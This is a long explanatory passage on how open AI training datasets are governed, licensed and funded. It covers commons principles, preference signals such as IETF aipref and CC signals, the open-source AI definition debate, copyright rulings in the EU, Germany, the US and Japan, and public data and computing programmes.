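People who create data specifically for a dataset can decide its terms together, but nobody can poll everyone who wrote the billions of pages in a web corpus. The corpus's maker can at most explain what it includes, let people object, and act on their objections. Whoever decides also needs a way to enforce the decision, which is hard once other people have copies. Terms work best on users who still need something from the publisher, such as next month's update or a fast connection.

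### Ostrom's conditions and data that anyone can copy

From her studies of shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, Elinor Ostrom listed eight features in 1990 that long-lasting commons tended to have. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, restates them for AI:

1. Everyone knows what the shared resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions and tie what people take to what they contribute.
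3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them.
4. Monitors answer to the users, or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
7. Governments accept the community's right to organise itself.
8. Large systems have several layers, with local groups inside wider ones.

Garrido-Merchán argues that data needs rules even though copying does not use it up, because the labour and equipment that keep it useful are limited. Somebody has to clean the data, document it, host it, defend its licence and record where it came from.

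The first condition therefore applies more to contributors than to users. An open dataset needs rules about who may add or change material. Wikipedia, for example, lets almost anyone edit most pages but restricts editing on pages that attract vandalism. An open dataset does not need to limit who may read it, and no one could reimpose such a limit after release.

Letting contributors help make the rules is practical when a project knows who they are. The GovLab's *A Blueprint to Unlock New Data Commons for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) advises libraries, universities and other data holders to design the rules with the people affected and record them in a formal agreement. A web corpus has far too many contributors for this, and most don't know their work is in it. If its makers held a vote anyway, AI developers would probably be over-represented among the few who took part.

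It is easy to monitor what people contribute to an open dataset but hard to monitor how they use it. Wikipedia's editors, for example, can see every change to an article. Herders who share a pasture can also see when a neighbour adds a cow, but outsiders cannot watch a company train a model, and few companies disclose what data they used.

Penalties are also limited once a company has a copy of the data, because the publisher can usually only complain or sue. Wikipedia's administrators, by contrast, can warn a disruptive editor, block the person for a day and then impose longer blocks. Garrido-Merchán rates graduated penalties as one of the least developed parts of AI commons, though the rating is a personal judgement based on published work. If the company relies on a live service, the publisher can also slow its connection or suspend or close its account. That threat is stronger for a daily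 news feed than for a collection of old books that a company needs to download only once.

### Open Future's six principles

Ostrom described what lasting institutions had in common. Tarkowski and Warso (2024), in *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, instead recommend what the makers of datasets should do. Their think tank, Open Future, proposes six principles:

1. Share as much as possible, and restrict only what is necessary.
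2. Document the data and how it was collected.
3. Respect the decisions of people who created the data or appear in it.
4. Protect the commons, which includes fair conditions for workers and some return from companies that profit.
5. Maintain the quality of the data.
6. Set up trusted institutions and involve the community.

These principles can conflict. If a volunteer withdraws a recording, deleting it follows the third principle but prevents researchers from checking earlier results against the same files. Tarkowski and Warso accept that the third principle is not absolute and give research as a possible exception, but they do not rank the six. Somebody still has to decide each case, so the sixth principle matters most in practice.

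Tarkowski and Warso also show that personal data can be open and impersonal data restricted. Common Voice publishes recordings of people's voices because the speakers made them for a public dataset. The books in HathiTrust, a digital library, are not private, but many are under copyright, so it lets researchers analyse the texts by computer without giving out copies to read.

### Six arrangements compared

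Volunteers for Common Voice read sentences aloud, and other volunteers check the recordings. Mozilla releases the resulting dataset without restrictions, giving up any copyright in it. More than half a million people have taken part (Gillin, 2026, *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust*).

Gillin reports that some communities that contributed to Common Voice began to ask who benefits when large AI companies use open data. Mozilla Data Collective, which launched in November 2025, lets contributors choose their own terms. They can share their data openly, require credit, allow only educational or research use, limit use to certain regions or ask for payment.

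**Share-alike licences.** Anyone may adapt a Wikipedia article, even for profit, but must credit the source and publish the adaptation under the same licence.

**Gated access.** Findata, a Finnish public authority, issues permits to use health records for research and other approved purposes. Permit holders analyse the data inside a secure computer system called Kapseli.

In a data trust, people hand control of their data to a trustee with a legal duty to act in their interest. In a data cooperative, members own the organisation, as in a credit union. MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative founded in 2015, lets people decide which studies may use their records.

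**Paid access for large users.** Wikimedia Enterprise sells companies a fast, reliable feed of Wikipedia and its sister projects.

| Example | Who decides the terms | Who may use the data | What users owe | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | Mozilla | Anyone | A promise not to identify speakers | Very little |
| Mozilla Data Collective | The contributors of each dataset | Depends on the terms | Nothing, credit or payment | Licences and control of downloads |
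| Wikipedia | The Wikimedia Foundation and volunteer editors | Anyone | Credit, and the same licence for adaptations | Authors' copyright claims |
| Findata | A public authority, under Finnish law | Permit holders | Use only for the approved purpose | The data stays in a secure system |
| MIDATA | Each person for their own records, and members for shared rules | Studies that people agree to join | Use only for the agreed study | Control of access, and contracts |
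| Wikimedia Enterprise | The Wikimedia Foundation | Customers, though the text is free elsewhere | A fee | A contract and the threat of losing the feed |

Share-alike licences work well between people who publish adaptations. If a company prints a revised Wikipedia article, others may copy the revision. Tarkowski and Warso doubt that the condition still holds once a developer has trained a model on the article. A licence gives permission on certain conditions, so a developer who needs no permission does not have to meet them. Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes the most widely used open licences, states in *Update on CC Signals* (2026) that in many cases its licence conditions do not apply to AI training, although in others they might.

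A stricter licence may therefore hurt human users more than AI companies. Hollich (2026), in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, advises using the most permissive Creative Commons licence that meets the owner's goals, because restrictive ones hinder human users "while doing little to prevent AI usage". A licence that forbids adaptations can stop a teacher from publishing a translated lesson, while an AI company may still be free to train on the original.

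Findata's secure system provides the strongest control because users never hold the records. But officials must judge every application, and a small research group may lack the time or money to apply. Hugging Face offers a much lighter restriction, letting owners ask users to register before they download a dataset. This shows the owner who wanted the data without turning anyone away, but the owner cannot see what users do with the files after downloading them.

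Trusts and cooperatives give contributors the most say, but someone has to pay for the meetings, lawyers and managers. Garrido-Merchán adds that large cooperatives struggle to monitor their members and usually lack the computing power to use the data themselves. Their bargaining power depends on having data that developers cannot easily get elsewhere. A cooperative of patients with a rare disease is in a much stronger position than one whose members contribute ordinary English text.

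Wikimedia Enterprise charges for speed and reliability and leaves the text free. This makes economic sense because servers and staff are rival, while the text is not. But companies can download the free copies instead of paying, which limits what the service can earn. It brought in roughly $3 million in the year to June 2024, about 2% of the Wikimedia Foundation's income.

For general text, charging for heavy server use does the least harm to openness. Letting contributors set their own terms makes more sense for recordings or specialist data that they would otherwise not share, and secure access is worth its drawbacks for medical records.

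### When a community does not want its data open

Copyright often gives a community no say over recordings of its own songs and stories. The rights may belong to the outsider who recorded them, or may have expired. A museum can then legally put the recordings online for anyone to use, even if the community considers some of them sacred or private.

Creative Commons has promoted open access for 25 years, but it now accepts that some heritage should stay restricted. *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Data* (Harris, 2026) introduces advice that Creative Commons wrote with Local Contexts, an organisation that works with Indigenous communities. Under this advice, museums and archives should seek a community's free, prior and informed consent, which means the community decides without pressure, in advance and with the facts. Sometimes the right decision may be not to digitise the material.

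The advice draws on the CARE principles for Indigenous data: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Indigenous researchers wrote them to complement the FAIR principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Garrido-Merchán points out that the FAIR principles do not cover who decides. A dataset could meet all four even if its publisher ignored the people it describes.

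Communities can also attach Local Contexts' Traditional Knowledge Labels to their material to tell outsiders what they expect. Harris's article includes a still from a film made with the Penobscot Nation, which uses the labels to ask users to credit the community and not to use the material commercially. The labels are not licences, so a community that wants to enforce its expectations needs a contract or control over the files.

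In 2018, about 2,500 people gave Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, more than 300 hours of recorded Māori speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition software but declined to release them openly, partly because it feared that foreign companies would sell the language back to its speakers. Its own licence requires that projects using the data benefit Māori. Researchers in Africa have developed NOODL, a licence that gives users in developing countries easier terms than users in rich ones. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) cites NOODL as a way to give marginalised language communities more power.

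Restricting such data has a drawback, since languages with little text gain the most from each additional collection. If Te Hiku's recordings were open, more developers could build tools for Māori speakers. But the speakers themselves lose much of this benefit when the data is restricted, and they would also suffer from misuse if it were open, which is a good reason to let them decide. Settling who speaks for them is harder. Members of a community may disagree, and a museum that consults an official council may never hear from people who want their family's recordings published or taken down.

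### What preference signals can express

A preference signal is a machine-readable statement of how an owner wants others to use a work. The robots.txt file is the oldest one in common use, but it only specifies which pages crawlers may fetch. A site can use it to block a particular company's crawler, but not to allow one use of a page and refuse another. Three newer projects aim to let owners express more detailed preferences.

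The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is working on a common vocabulary. The draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, has two categories, one for training generative AI models and one for search. A site that wanted search engines to list its pages but did not want developers to train on them would write:

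train-ai=n, search=y

If an owner leaves out a category, the preference is unknown. If two statements about the same page conflict, the stricter one applies.

The draft leaves out several preferences that owners want to express. "Search" does not cover AI-written summaries, and the working group removed its proposed terms for AI output because members could not agree on them. A newspaper could refuse training but could not specifically refuse chatbot summaries of that morning's stories. A photographer could not allow training only for research, or only in return for credit.

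Progress has been slow. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page gave August 2026 as the target for a proposed standard, but the 19 August draft still carried a warning that it did not reflect the group's consensus. In March, a chair of the group told other IETF members that the group makes progress at special meetings but little between them, according to the minutes (IETF (2026)).

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a website ask for credit, a subscription, a fee each time a crawler fetches a page, or a fee each time an AI system uses the page in an answer. Reddit, Yahoo and other web companies backed the standard at its launch in September 2025, and version 1.0 followed that December. Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which deliver pages for many websites, support RSL and can turn away crawlers that have no licence. However, a site cannot easily check whether a company has paid for every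 answer that uses its pages.

Creative Commons announced its own system, CC signals, in June 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the first draft let owners ask AI developers for money or in-kind help, for themselves or for the wider commons. Owners could also allow only open-source models to use their work. Creative Commons' general counsel argued at the launch that one person's preference has no influence on AI companies, but that many people making the same demand could change their behavior (Creative Commons).

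Creative Commons planned a test version of CC Signals for November 2025 but changed course after its supporters consistently said that signals without enforcement do not shift power. Harris (2026) explains in *Advancing CC Signals* that CC Signals is now a standard contract for organisations that offer bulk access to a collection. The Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment and the Munch Museum were among those that met in Chicago in November to work on it, and a public test version is due in early 2027. Under the plan Creative Commons set out in May, the heaviest users may face more conditions, while public-interest uses would be exempt.

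### Why a signal without enforcement may fail

Suppose a developer gains *v* by ignoring an owner's terms, has a probability *p* of being caught, and would lose *F* if caught. Ignoring the terms pays whenever

*v* > *p* × *F*

Suppose the text is worth $1 million to the developer, the penalty is $5 million, and the chance of being caught is 10%. The expected penalty is then only $500,000. To deter the developer, the owner would need more than a 20% chance of proving the breach, so owners need monitoring as well as penalties. Requiring developers to disclose their training data would raise the chance of proving a breach.

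For a bare preference signal, *F* is zero unless the law attaches consequences to it or the developer cares about its reputation. Reputation is probably one reason the large companies' crawlers mostly obey robots.txt, but it has less effect on a small company that few people have heard of. Keller and Thomson state that their vocabulary does not ensure that anyone follows a preference, and the working group's members agreed in March that they were not building technical enforcement (IETF).

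A contract creates a real penalty, but only for those who sign it. A company can avoid signing by scraping the same material from the public website or getting a copy from somebody else. A museum that adopts the new CC Signals contract will therefore have to make its official download more attractive than scraping, for instance by providing cleaner files and regular updates.

### What AI companies could give back

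AI companies have their own reasons to support open collections. Invest in Open Infrastructure, a non-profit that studies how to fund such collections, argues that companies need good sources to stay online and open to their crawlers. About 5.6 million websites had blocked OpenAI's training crawler by December 2025, nearly 70% more than six months earlier. But each company also has a reason to let a competitor pay to keep a library's website running.

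The Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* proposes that data creators bargain as groups. It also argues that many AI companies would gain from stricter rules, since they sell text that competitors can copy and train on. In its hypothetical example, a company is about to lose $5 billion in contracts to a rival that has copied its model's abilities. Rules that stopped the copying would save those contracts but require the company to pay $3 billion for data, leaving it $2 billion better off.

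That argument assumes the two rules would be adopted together. A company would prefer a rule that protects its own output without one that makes it pay for other people's, and it could lobby for only the first. The newsletter also concedes that collective bargaining and open data conflict. If one publisher releases its medical textbooks for free, developers have less reason to pay another publisher for similar ones. The newsletter suggests that communities should always remain free to publish openly, and that governments or standards bodies might define some material as free for anyone to train on.

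Some contributors want credit more than money. Creative Commons considers attribution a requirement wherever it is technically possible, beginning with systems that look up documents before they answer, because those systems can record which documents they used. Giving credit for facts learned in training is much harder. In May, Creative Commons blamed this on developers' design choices. By November, it acknowledged in its account of CC Signals that nobody can generally trace a current model's answer to a particular training source. Even OLMoTrace, which finds training text that matches a model's output, does not show which text caused an answer.

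### Must "open source AI" include its training data?

"Open source" software is software that anyone may use, study, change and share, and whose source code is available for doing so. An AI model has no exact equivalent of source code. Its weights let someone run or fine-tune it, but not rebuild it.

The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition of open source software since 1998, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet the definition, a developer must release the model's weights and code. The developer does not have to release the training data, but must describe all of it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and explain where to get any data that is publicly available or for sale.

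The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI does not require developers to release all their training data, and the Initiative defends this choice on practical grounds. A hospital cannot publish its patients' records, and a developer may be allowed to train on web pages but not to republish them. If the definition required developers to release every document, open source AI could hardly exist in fields such as medicine.

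Critics reply that a description cannot replace data that nobody else can get. Even with a perfect description of one hospital's scans, a skilled person cannot check the originals for errors, or build an equivalent model without similar scans. The Free Software Foundation holds that a model is not free software unless its training data is free too. It accepts that developers may have good moral reasons to withhold medical data, but would still call the resulting model non-free.

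Creative Commons takes a similar view of the data. When developers cannot share a dataset, it encourages them to provide a detailed summary but wants them to call the dataset closed. It quotes Liv Marte Nordhaug, head of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, who worries that a looser standard for AI would undermine the open data movement. Meta objected for the opposite reason. It has called its Llama models open source, although their licence restricts some uses and the company discloses little about their training data.

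*Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025), a white paper from the Open Source Initiative and Open Future, recommends publishing more data openly and using arrangements such as trusts and cooperatives for the rest. It also recommends giving the people who look after collections, and those whom AI systems affect, a say alongside developers.

A strict definition would reward the few developers who publish everything, such as Ai2, but give the others no reason to describe their data carefully. The current definition rewards good descriptions but gives developers no extra credit for releasing the data.

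Creative Commons suggests a tiered approach, in which a model's components could qualify separately as digital public goods. A label with separate entries for weights, code and data would avoid much of the dispute. A company that only wants to fine-tune a model could check the entry for weights, and a researcher who wants to find out why it goes wrong could check whether the data is available.

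## What do the law and public funding do for open training data?

Copyright law often lets a developer train on other people's text in private but not publish that text as an open dataset. Both involve copying, but publishing also gives the public copies to read, which most of the exceptions that developers rely on for training do not allow. A developer that keeps its corpus private can therefore be in a stronger legal position than one that shares it.

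Governments can avoid this problem by releasing material that they own or whose copyright has expired. They have released a good deal of it, though the EU and India have committed far more new money to computing power than to data.

### Copying a work and publishing it

EU law gives copyright owners separate rights to control who copies a work and who makes it available to the public. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) quotes both rights, along with the exception that AI developers use for text and data mining, which is the analysis of works by computer to find patterns and other information. The exception permits "reproductions" of works that the developer can lawfully access, but not making those works available to others.

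A laboratory may download a million news articles from sites that have not opted out, keep them on its own servers, and train a model on them without the publishers' permission. It does need their permission to post the articles online so that outsiders can search for errors and repeat the training.

The distinction protects publishers from losing readers, who could read the posted articles instead of visiting the newspaper. But it also discourages developers from releasing training data for outsiders to check. The Pile, for instance, included Books3, a collection of about 197,000 pirated books. A Danish anti-piracy group had Books3 taken offline in 2023. Companies that had already trained on it kept their models, but researchers lost the easiest way to study that training data.

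The rules differ by country.

| | Copying text to train a model | Publishing the copied text |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Allowed if access is lawful and the owner has not opted out (research bodies may ignore opt-outs) | Needs permission |
| United States | Often fair use, according to the first rulings on language models | Much harder to defend as fair use |
| Japan | Allowed unless it unreasonably harms the owner | Probably allowed if recipients only analyse the text |
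| Britain | Allowed without permission only for non-commercial research | Needs permission, even to give a copy to one other person |

### Europe's opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. One lets research organisations, libraries and museums copy works to mine them for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. The other lets anyone copy works to mine them for any purpose, unless the owner has reserved the right. For online content, that reservation must be machine-readable.

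The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, is considering its first case on generative AI, in which the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the judges, gave his opinion. He considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but he still took the view that the mining exception generally covers training. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the court's press release on the case, states that the opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

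According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Szpunar would bar developers from taking works from obvious pirate sites or getting around technical barriers, and would require them to respect opt-outs. A robots.txt file would count as an opt-out, and a sentence in a site's terms of use might also count if current crawlers can reliably understand it.

Szpunar also considered chatbots that look up an article before answering. In his view, they are free to repeat its facts, but they can infringe the publisher's rights if they reuse its wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. If the judges agree, people and AI agents could still freely share facts from the news.

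### The German rulings on LAION

A German photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures in 2021 while building LAION-5B. The dataset holds only links and captions, but LAION had to download each picture temporarily to check that the caption matched. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) notes that the case concerns this copying, not the training of any model.

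A Hamburg court dismissed Robert Kneschke's claim against LAION in September 2024, and a higher court there dismissed his appeal in December 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, the appeal judges applied both mining exceptions. They counted creating and publishing the dataset as scientific research, even though companies could use it too.

The agency that sold Kneschke's pictures had a ban on bots on its website, written in ordinary language. The appeal judges held that software in 2021 could not reliably interpret such a ban, so it was not machine-readable. Under Szpunar's test, the same words might be a valid opt-out today, because language models can read them. Developers would then find it harder to work out which sites have opted out, because checking robots.txt would no longer be enough.

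Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's case against LAION on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge confirmed that downloading the picture counted as copying it, so the remaining question is whether an exception applies. Kneschke's lawyer argued that checking one picture against one caption is not data mining, while LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example. The judge said the court might have to refer questions to the EU's highest court before ruling. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the decision.

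A victory for LAION would not settle the legal status of FineWeb or Dolma, which contain the text of web pages and not just their addresses. Makers of text datasets could publish only links, as LAION does, but pages change and disappear, so later users could not obtain the same corpus.

### When the model itself counts as a copy

A Munich court went further in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against Suno, which makes an AI song generator. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a branch of Britain's journalists' union, reports that the court found infringement in the training, the model itself, offering the model to the public, and its output. Because people could extract the original songs from the model, the court compared it to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly. A British court had earlier reached the opposite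 conclusion about an image generator.

If other courts follow the Munich ruling, developers of open-weight models will face more legal risk than developers of closed ones. A company that runs its own model can block output that resembles a known song, but a developer loses that control once it publishes the weights. A court might also treat each download of the model as a new copy of the songs inside it. Developers could reduce this risk by removing duplicates from the training data and using training methods that discourage memorisation, as the makers of Apertus did.

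### Fair use in the United States

American courts decide case by case whether an unauthorised use of a work is fair. They weigh the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much the user took and the effect on the work's market.

In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, scanned them and thrown away the paper. Alsup allowed the scanning too, partly because the company had replaced its paper copies with digital ones and had not redistributed them. That reasoning would not protect a library that did the same and then published the scans for everyone to train on.

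Judge Alsup did not excuse Anthropic for downloading more than seven million pirated books to keep in a permanent library. In September 2025 the company agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but on narrower grounds, because the 13 authors who sued had offered too little evidence that Meta's Llama models hurt sales of their books. Chhabria thought training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books by uploading parts of them while it downloaded others from a file-sharing network.

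In February 2025, another federal judge had ruled against the AI developer Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on summaries from Thomson Reuters, a direct competitor. An appeals court agreed to review the decision. Trial judges do not have to follow one another, so none of these rulings settles the law for the whole country. The Munich court also had to apply American law to Suno's training in the United States, and it did not accept fair use as a defence.

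An older case helps explain why many digitised books remain closed. In 2015, an appeals court allowed Google to scan whole books without permission for a search engine that shows only short extracts. The judges relied on the fact that readers could not use the extracts in place of the book. The copies were therefore lawful only if Google kept most of the text of copyrighted books from the public.

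### Japan's broader exception

Japan's copyright law comes closest to treating training and sharing alike. Since 2019 it has allowed people to use a work by any method for purposes such as computer analysis, if they do not intend to enjoy the ideas or feelings the work expresses. An earlier version covered only recording and adapting works, but the current one can also cover passing copies to other developers so that they do not each have to collect the same text.

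A dataset of recent novels on an open website would probably still fall outside Japan's copyright exception, because visitors could read the novels for pleasure. The exception also does not apply if the use unreasonably harms the copyright owner. The usual example is a company that sells a database for analysis and loses customers because someone else copies it. The exception is therefore most useful for datasets shared among developers who agree to use them only for training.

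### What developers must disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Open-source developers must do so too. In the official template, companies name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of text collected, with a shorter list for small companies. The European Commission gained the power to fine companies in August 2026. In November 2025, it had proposed delaying other parts of the Act but not the summary requirement.

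Cornelißen reports that Szpunar pointed to this summary when considering how owners could check whether developers had respected their opt-outs. The summary is more useful to owners of large sites, since most sites fall outside the top 10%. But if a developer names an open corpus such as FineWeb as a source, even the owner of a tiny site can search it for their pages, which they couldn't do with a secret corpus.

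*How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (Castro, 2026) describes a similar California law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish high-level summaries of their datasets, including whether they contain personal information, but neither law requires anyone to publish the data itself. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that complying with it would reveal trade secrets.

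### Do restrictive rules drive AI development away?

Castro, who directs the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that they do. He writes mainly about personal data on public websites, which EU privacy law protects and most American privacy law does not. He expects companies to train their models in countries with permissive laws, leaving countries with restrictive laws dependent on AI from abroad. He points out that American organisations produced 40 notable models in a year, compared with 15 from China and three from the EU.

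Castro acknowledges that access to data is only one possible cause of this gap. The Center for Data Innovation's *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet* puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at about 5% and America's at roughly 75%. That is 0.6 notable models per percentage point of computing power in the EU and 0.53 in the United States. The EU's three models are too few for a firm comparison, and strict rules may discourage companies from building data centres. But the difference in computing power is large enough to explain the gap even if data rules had no effect.

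His proposed remedy is also less permissive than his argument suggests. He would give legal protection to developers who respect machine-readable opt-outs, filter out sensitive personal details and describe their data in general terms. The EU already has similar requirements for opt-outs and data descriptions. Fan and colleagues' experiments suggest that respecting opt-outs barely lowers a small model's scores on general tests, so the EU's opt-out requirement is unlikely to do much damage by itself. Requiring permission in advance would do far more damage, because most owners of web pages would never answer.

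### Consent and payment

Creators object that an opt-out puts the burden on them. After the first LAION ruling, a lawyer quoted in PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) said photographers might be troubled that the research exception overrode an opt-out the court seemed willing to accept. Like Company complains that Gemini reproduced parts of its articles without permission or payment. Its lawyer told the EU's highest court that "we are deciding the future of quality journalism," according to Courthouse News.

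Opting out gives a publisher bargaining power only if the AI company needs its text. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain, although no competition authority has found that they can. A small news site that blocks Google's AI may lose readers to a site that doesn't.

Individual licences can pay creators, but they make open datasets less likely. In 2024, HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which an AI company would license each book for three years for $5,000, split between author and publisher. At that price, licensing a million books would cost $5 billion, and the licences would cover one company's training without letting anyone publish the text. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing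 economy run by foreign multinationals, without solving the problems of consent and fair payment.

A government could instead give developers a right to train on copyrighted works and charge them a share of their revenue. A committee of Indian officials proposed this in December 2025. Under its proposal, one body would collect the money and owners could not refuse. A non-profit laboratory with no revenue from its model would pay little or nothing. Creators would be paid, but many of them value the right to refuse more than the money.

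Belgian law sets up supervised negotiations between publishers and online services, aiming to strengthen publishers' position without forcing a deal. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports the Advocate General's view that EU law does not in principle prevent this. He added that publishers must remain free to refuse permission or to give it without charge. The freedom to give permission without charge matters for open data, because compulsory payment could stop a publisher from giving its articles to everyone.

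None of these schemes would by itself let anyone publish the text. A public body could make that possible by buying the right to release particular collections, much as Heidi Williams suggested for Celera's genes. This would make the most sense for older books and local newspapers that earn their owners little but would help models in languages with few other sources of text.

### What public bodies have released

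Public bodies hold a lot of material that raises no copyright problem. Works that US federal employees write as part of their jobs have no copyright in the United States, and old books are in the public domain.

| Programme | Money | What it has delivered |
|---|---|---|
| EU data spaces | Up to €2 billion of EU money planned in 2020 | Shared systems in fields such as health and farming, often with restricted access |
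| Britain's National Data Library | More than £100 million | Pilot projects by early 2026 |
| India's AIKosh | About ₹200 crore ($24 million) | More than 5,500 datasets by late 2025 |
| US data.gov | Agencies pay for their own data | A catalogue of about 300,000 datasets |
| Harvard's Institutional Books | Gifts from Microsoft and OpenAI | 983,004 books, or 242 billion tokens |

The number of datasets is a poor guide to their value for training. One entry in a government catalogue may be a small spreadsheet, which is useful to an agent looking up a fact but adds almost nothing to a training corpus.

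In 2025, Harvard released the text of books from its library that Google had scanned and the university judged to be in the public domain. The collection's 242 billion tokens are less than 2% of the size of FineWeb but more than half the size of the Comma dataset. Most of the books are at least a century old, so they will not supply the everyday modern writing that Comma lacks. The first release also required users to accept terms that barred commercial use, so it was not openly licensed even though the books are free of copyright.

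Europe's effort began earlier but has produced less text for training. The EU set out in 2020 to create common data spaces, in which organisations in one field share data under agreed rules. Many of these spaces restrict access, which makes them closer to club goods than public goods. In *A data pathway to building public AI*, Tarkowski judges that the data spaces have not fully achieved their goals after five years. The Data Union Strategy of November 2025 relies on new Data Labs to gather data from the spaces, check its quality and supply it to AI developers. Tarkowski considers the labs a good starting point but wants them to follow the principles of a commons, so that the public shares in the benefits.

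A public supplier can also withdraw its data. In early 2025, after the US administration changed, about 2,000 of the 308,000 datasets listed on data.gov (less than 1%) disappeared. Some of the changes were routine, but health agencies also took down pages and data to comply with presidential orders. A judge later ordered them to restore some of it. In May, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped updating its database of disasters that cost at least a billion dollars.

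Because data is non-rival, outsiders could save much of what was at risk. Harvard's law library copied more than 311,000 datasets from data.gov, about 16 terabytes. But copies cannot replace future measurements. The non-profit Climate Central later revived the disaster database, but it had to pay for the work the government had stopped doing. A cancelled survey is even harder to replace, because nobody can collect the missed responses later.

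A US executive order in November 2025 also launched the Genesis Mission, which is to train AI models on federal scientific datasets using the Department of Energy's supercomputers. Some of that data is sensitive or belongs to private partners, so the mission could improve publicly funded models without adding much open data.

Smaller countries face more basic costs. The Digital Public Goods Alliance identifies the resources needed to produce and share open data as a barrier, and calls for funded toolkits that governments could adapt to collect, extract and prepare the data. These toolkits would save each country from solving the same problems, but someone would still have to digitise the local archives.

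### Is open data enough without public computing power?

Tan and colleagues argue that publishing data and models will not make AI widely accessible unless the public also pays for the computers and institutions needed to use them. They note that in early 2026 people downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1 8B about 6 million times a month, but the fully open OLMo 3 7B only 170,000 times. They cite LAION as an exception, because it has access to public supercomputers and its model for matching sounds to text had 14 million monthly downloads.

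Downloads measure popularity more than quality, and developers may choose Llama because they already have software for it. LAION's models are also much cheaper to train than leading language models.

India's budget reflects the same view of what is scarce. Its national AI programme allocated 44% of its roughly ₹10,370 crore ($1.25 billion) to computing power and 2% to the dataset platform. The EU has also announced €20 billion for large AI computing centres. Such spending can help the biggest companies least, because they already have computers, but only if the authorities reserve the machines for people who would otherwise have no access to them.

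Public computing power is more useful for training large models when it is concentrated on a few projects. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions, recently received more than 10 million hours on high-end AI chips. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is optimistic for the older machines, that time would provide 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. By the usual estimate of 6 × *N* × *D*, this is enough to train the larger Apertus model twice. It is also a seventh of a 10²⁶-operation run, so Europe could train a respectable model if it did not divide the time among many projects. Tan and colleagues admit that the group's models so far are unremarkable compared with the best open-weight models.

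They also respond to the objection that companies already provide cheap access by pointing out that companies can withdraw it, as Alibaba did in April 2026 when it ended the free version of its coding tool. They cite GPS and the Hubble Space Telescope in response to the concern that public projects are wasteful, and suggest redirecting money that governments already spend on AI. GPS and Hubble show that public projects can succeed, but not that a typical one will. A government could limit the risk by funding proven groups such as Ai2 or the Apertus team before creating new institutions.

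Tarkowski agrees that data needs computing power and an open model built for public purposes, and warns that without them, shared data could mainly benefit large companies. He adds that data is worth sharing for reasons besides AI. Researchers can check a corpus for abuse images without training a model on it, an agent can look up a census figure with one request, and a historian can read Harvard's books on an ordinary laptop.

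Training large models on open data therefore requires public computing power, but many other uses of open data do not. Governments could get more from both open data and public computing by requiring projects that train on public machines to publish their data and methods. Under current EU law, those projects could publish only text that is free of copyright or that they have permission to share, so this requirement would work best alongside a broader right to share training data for research.
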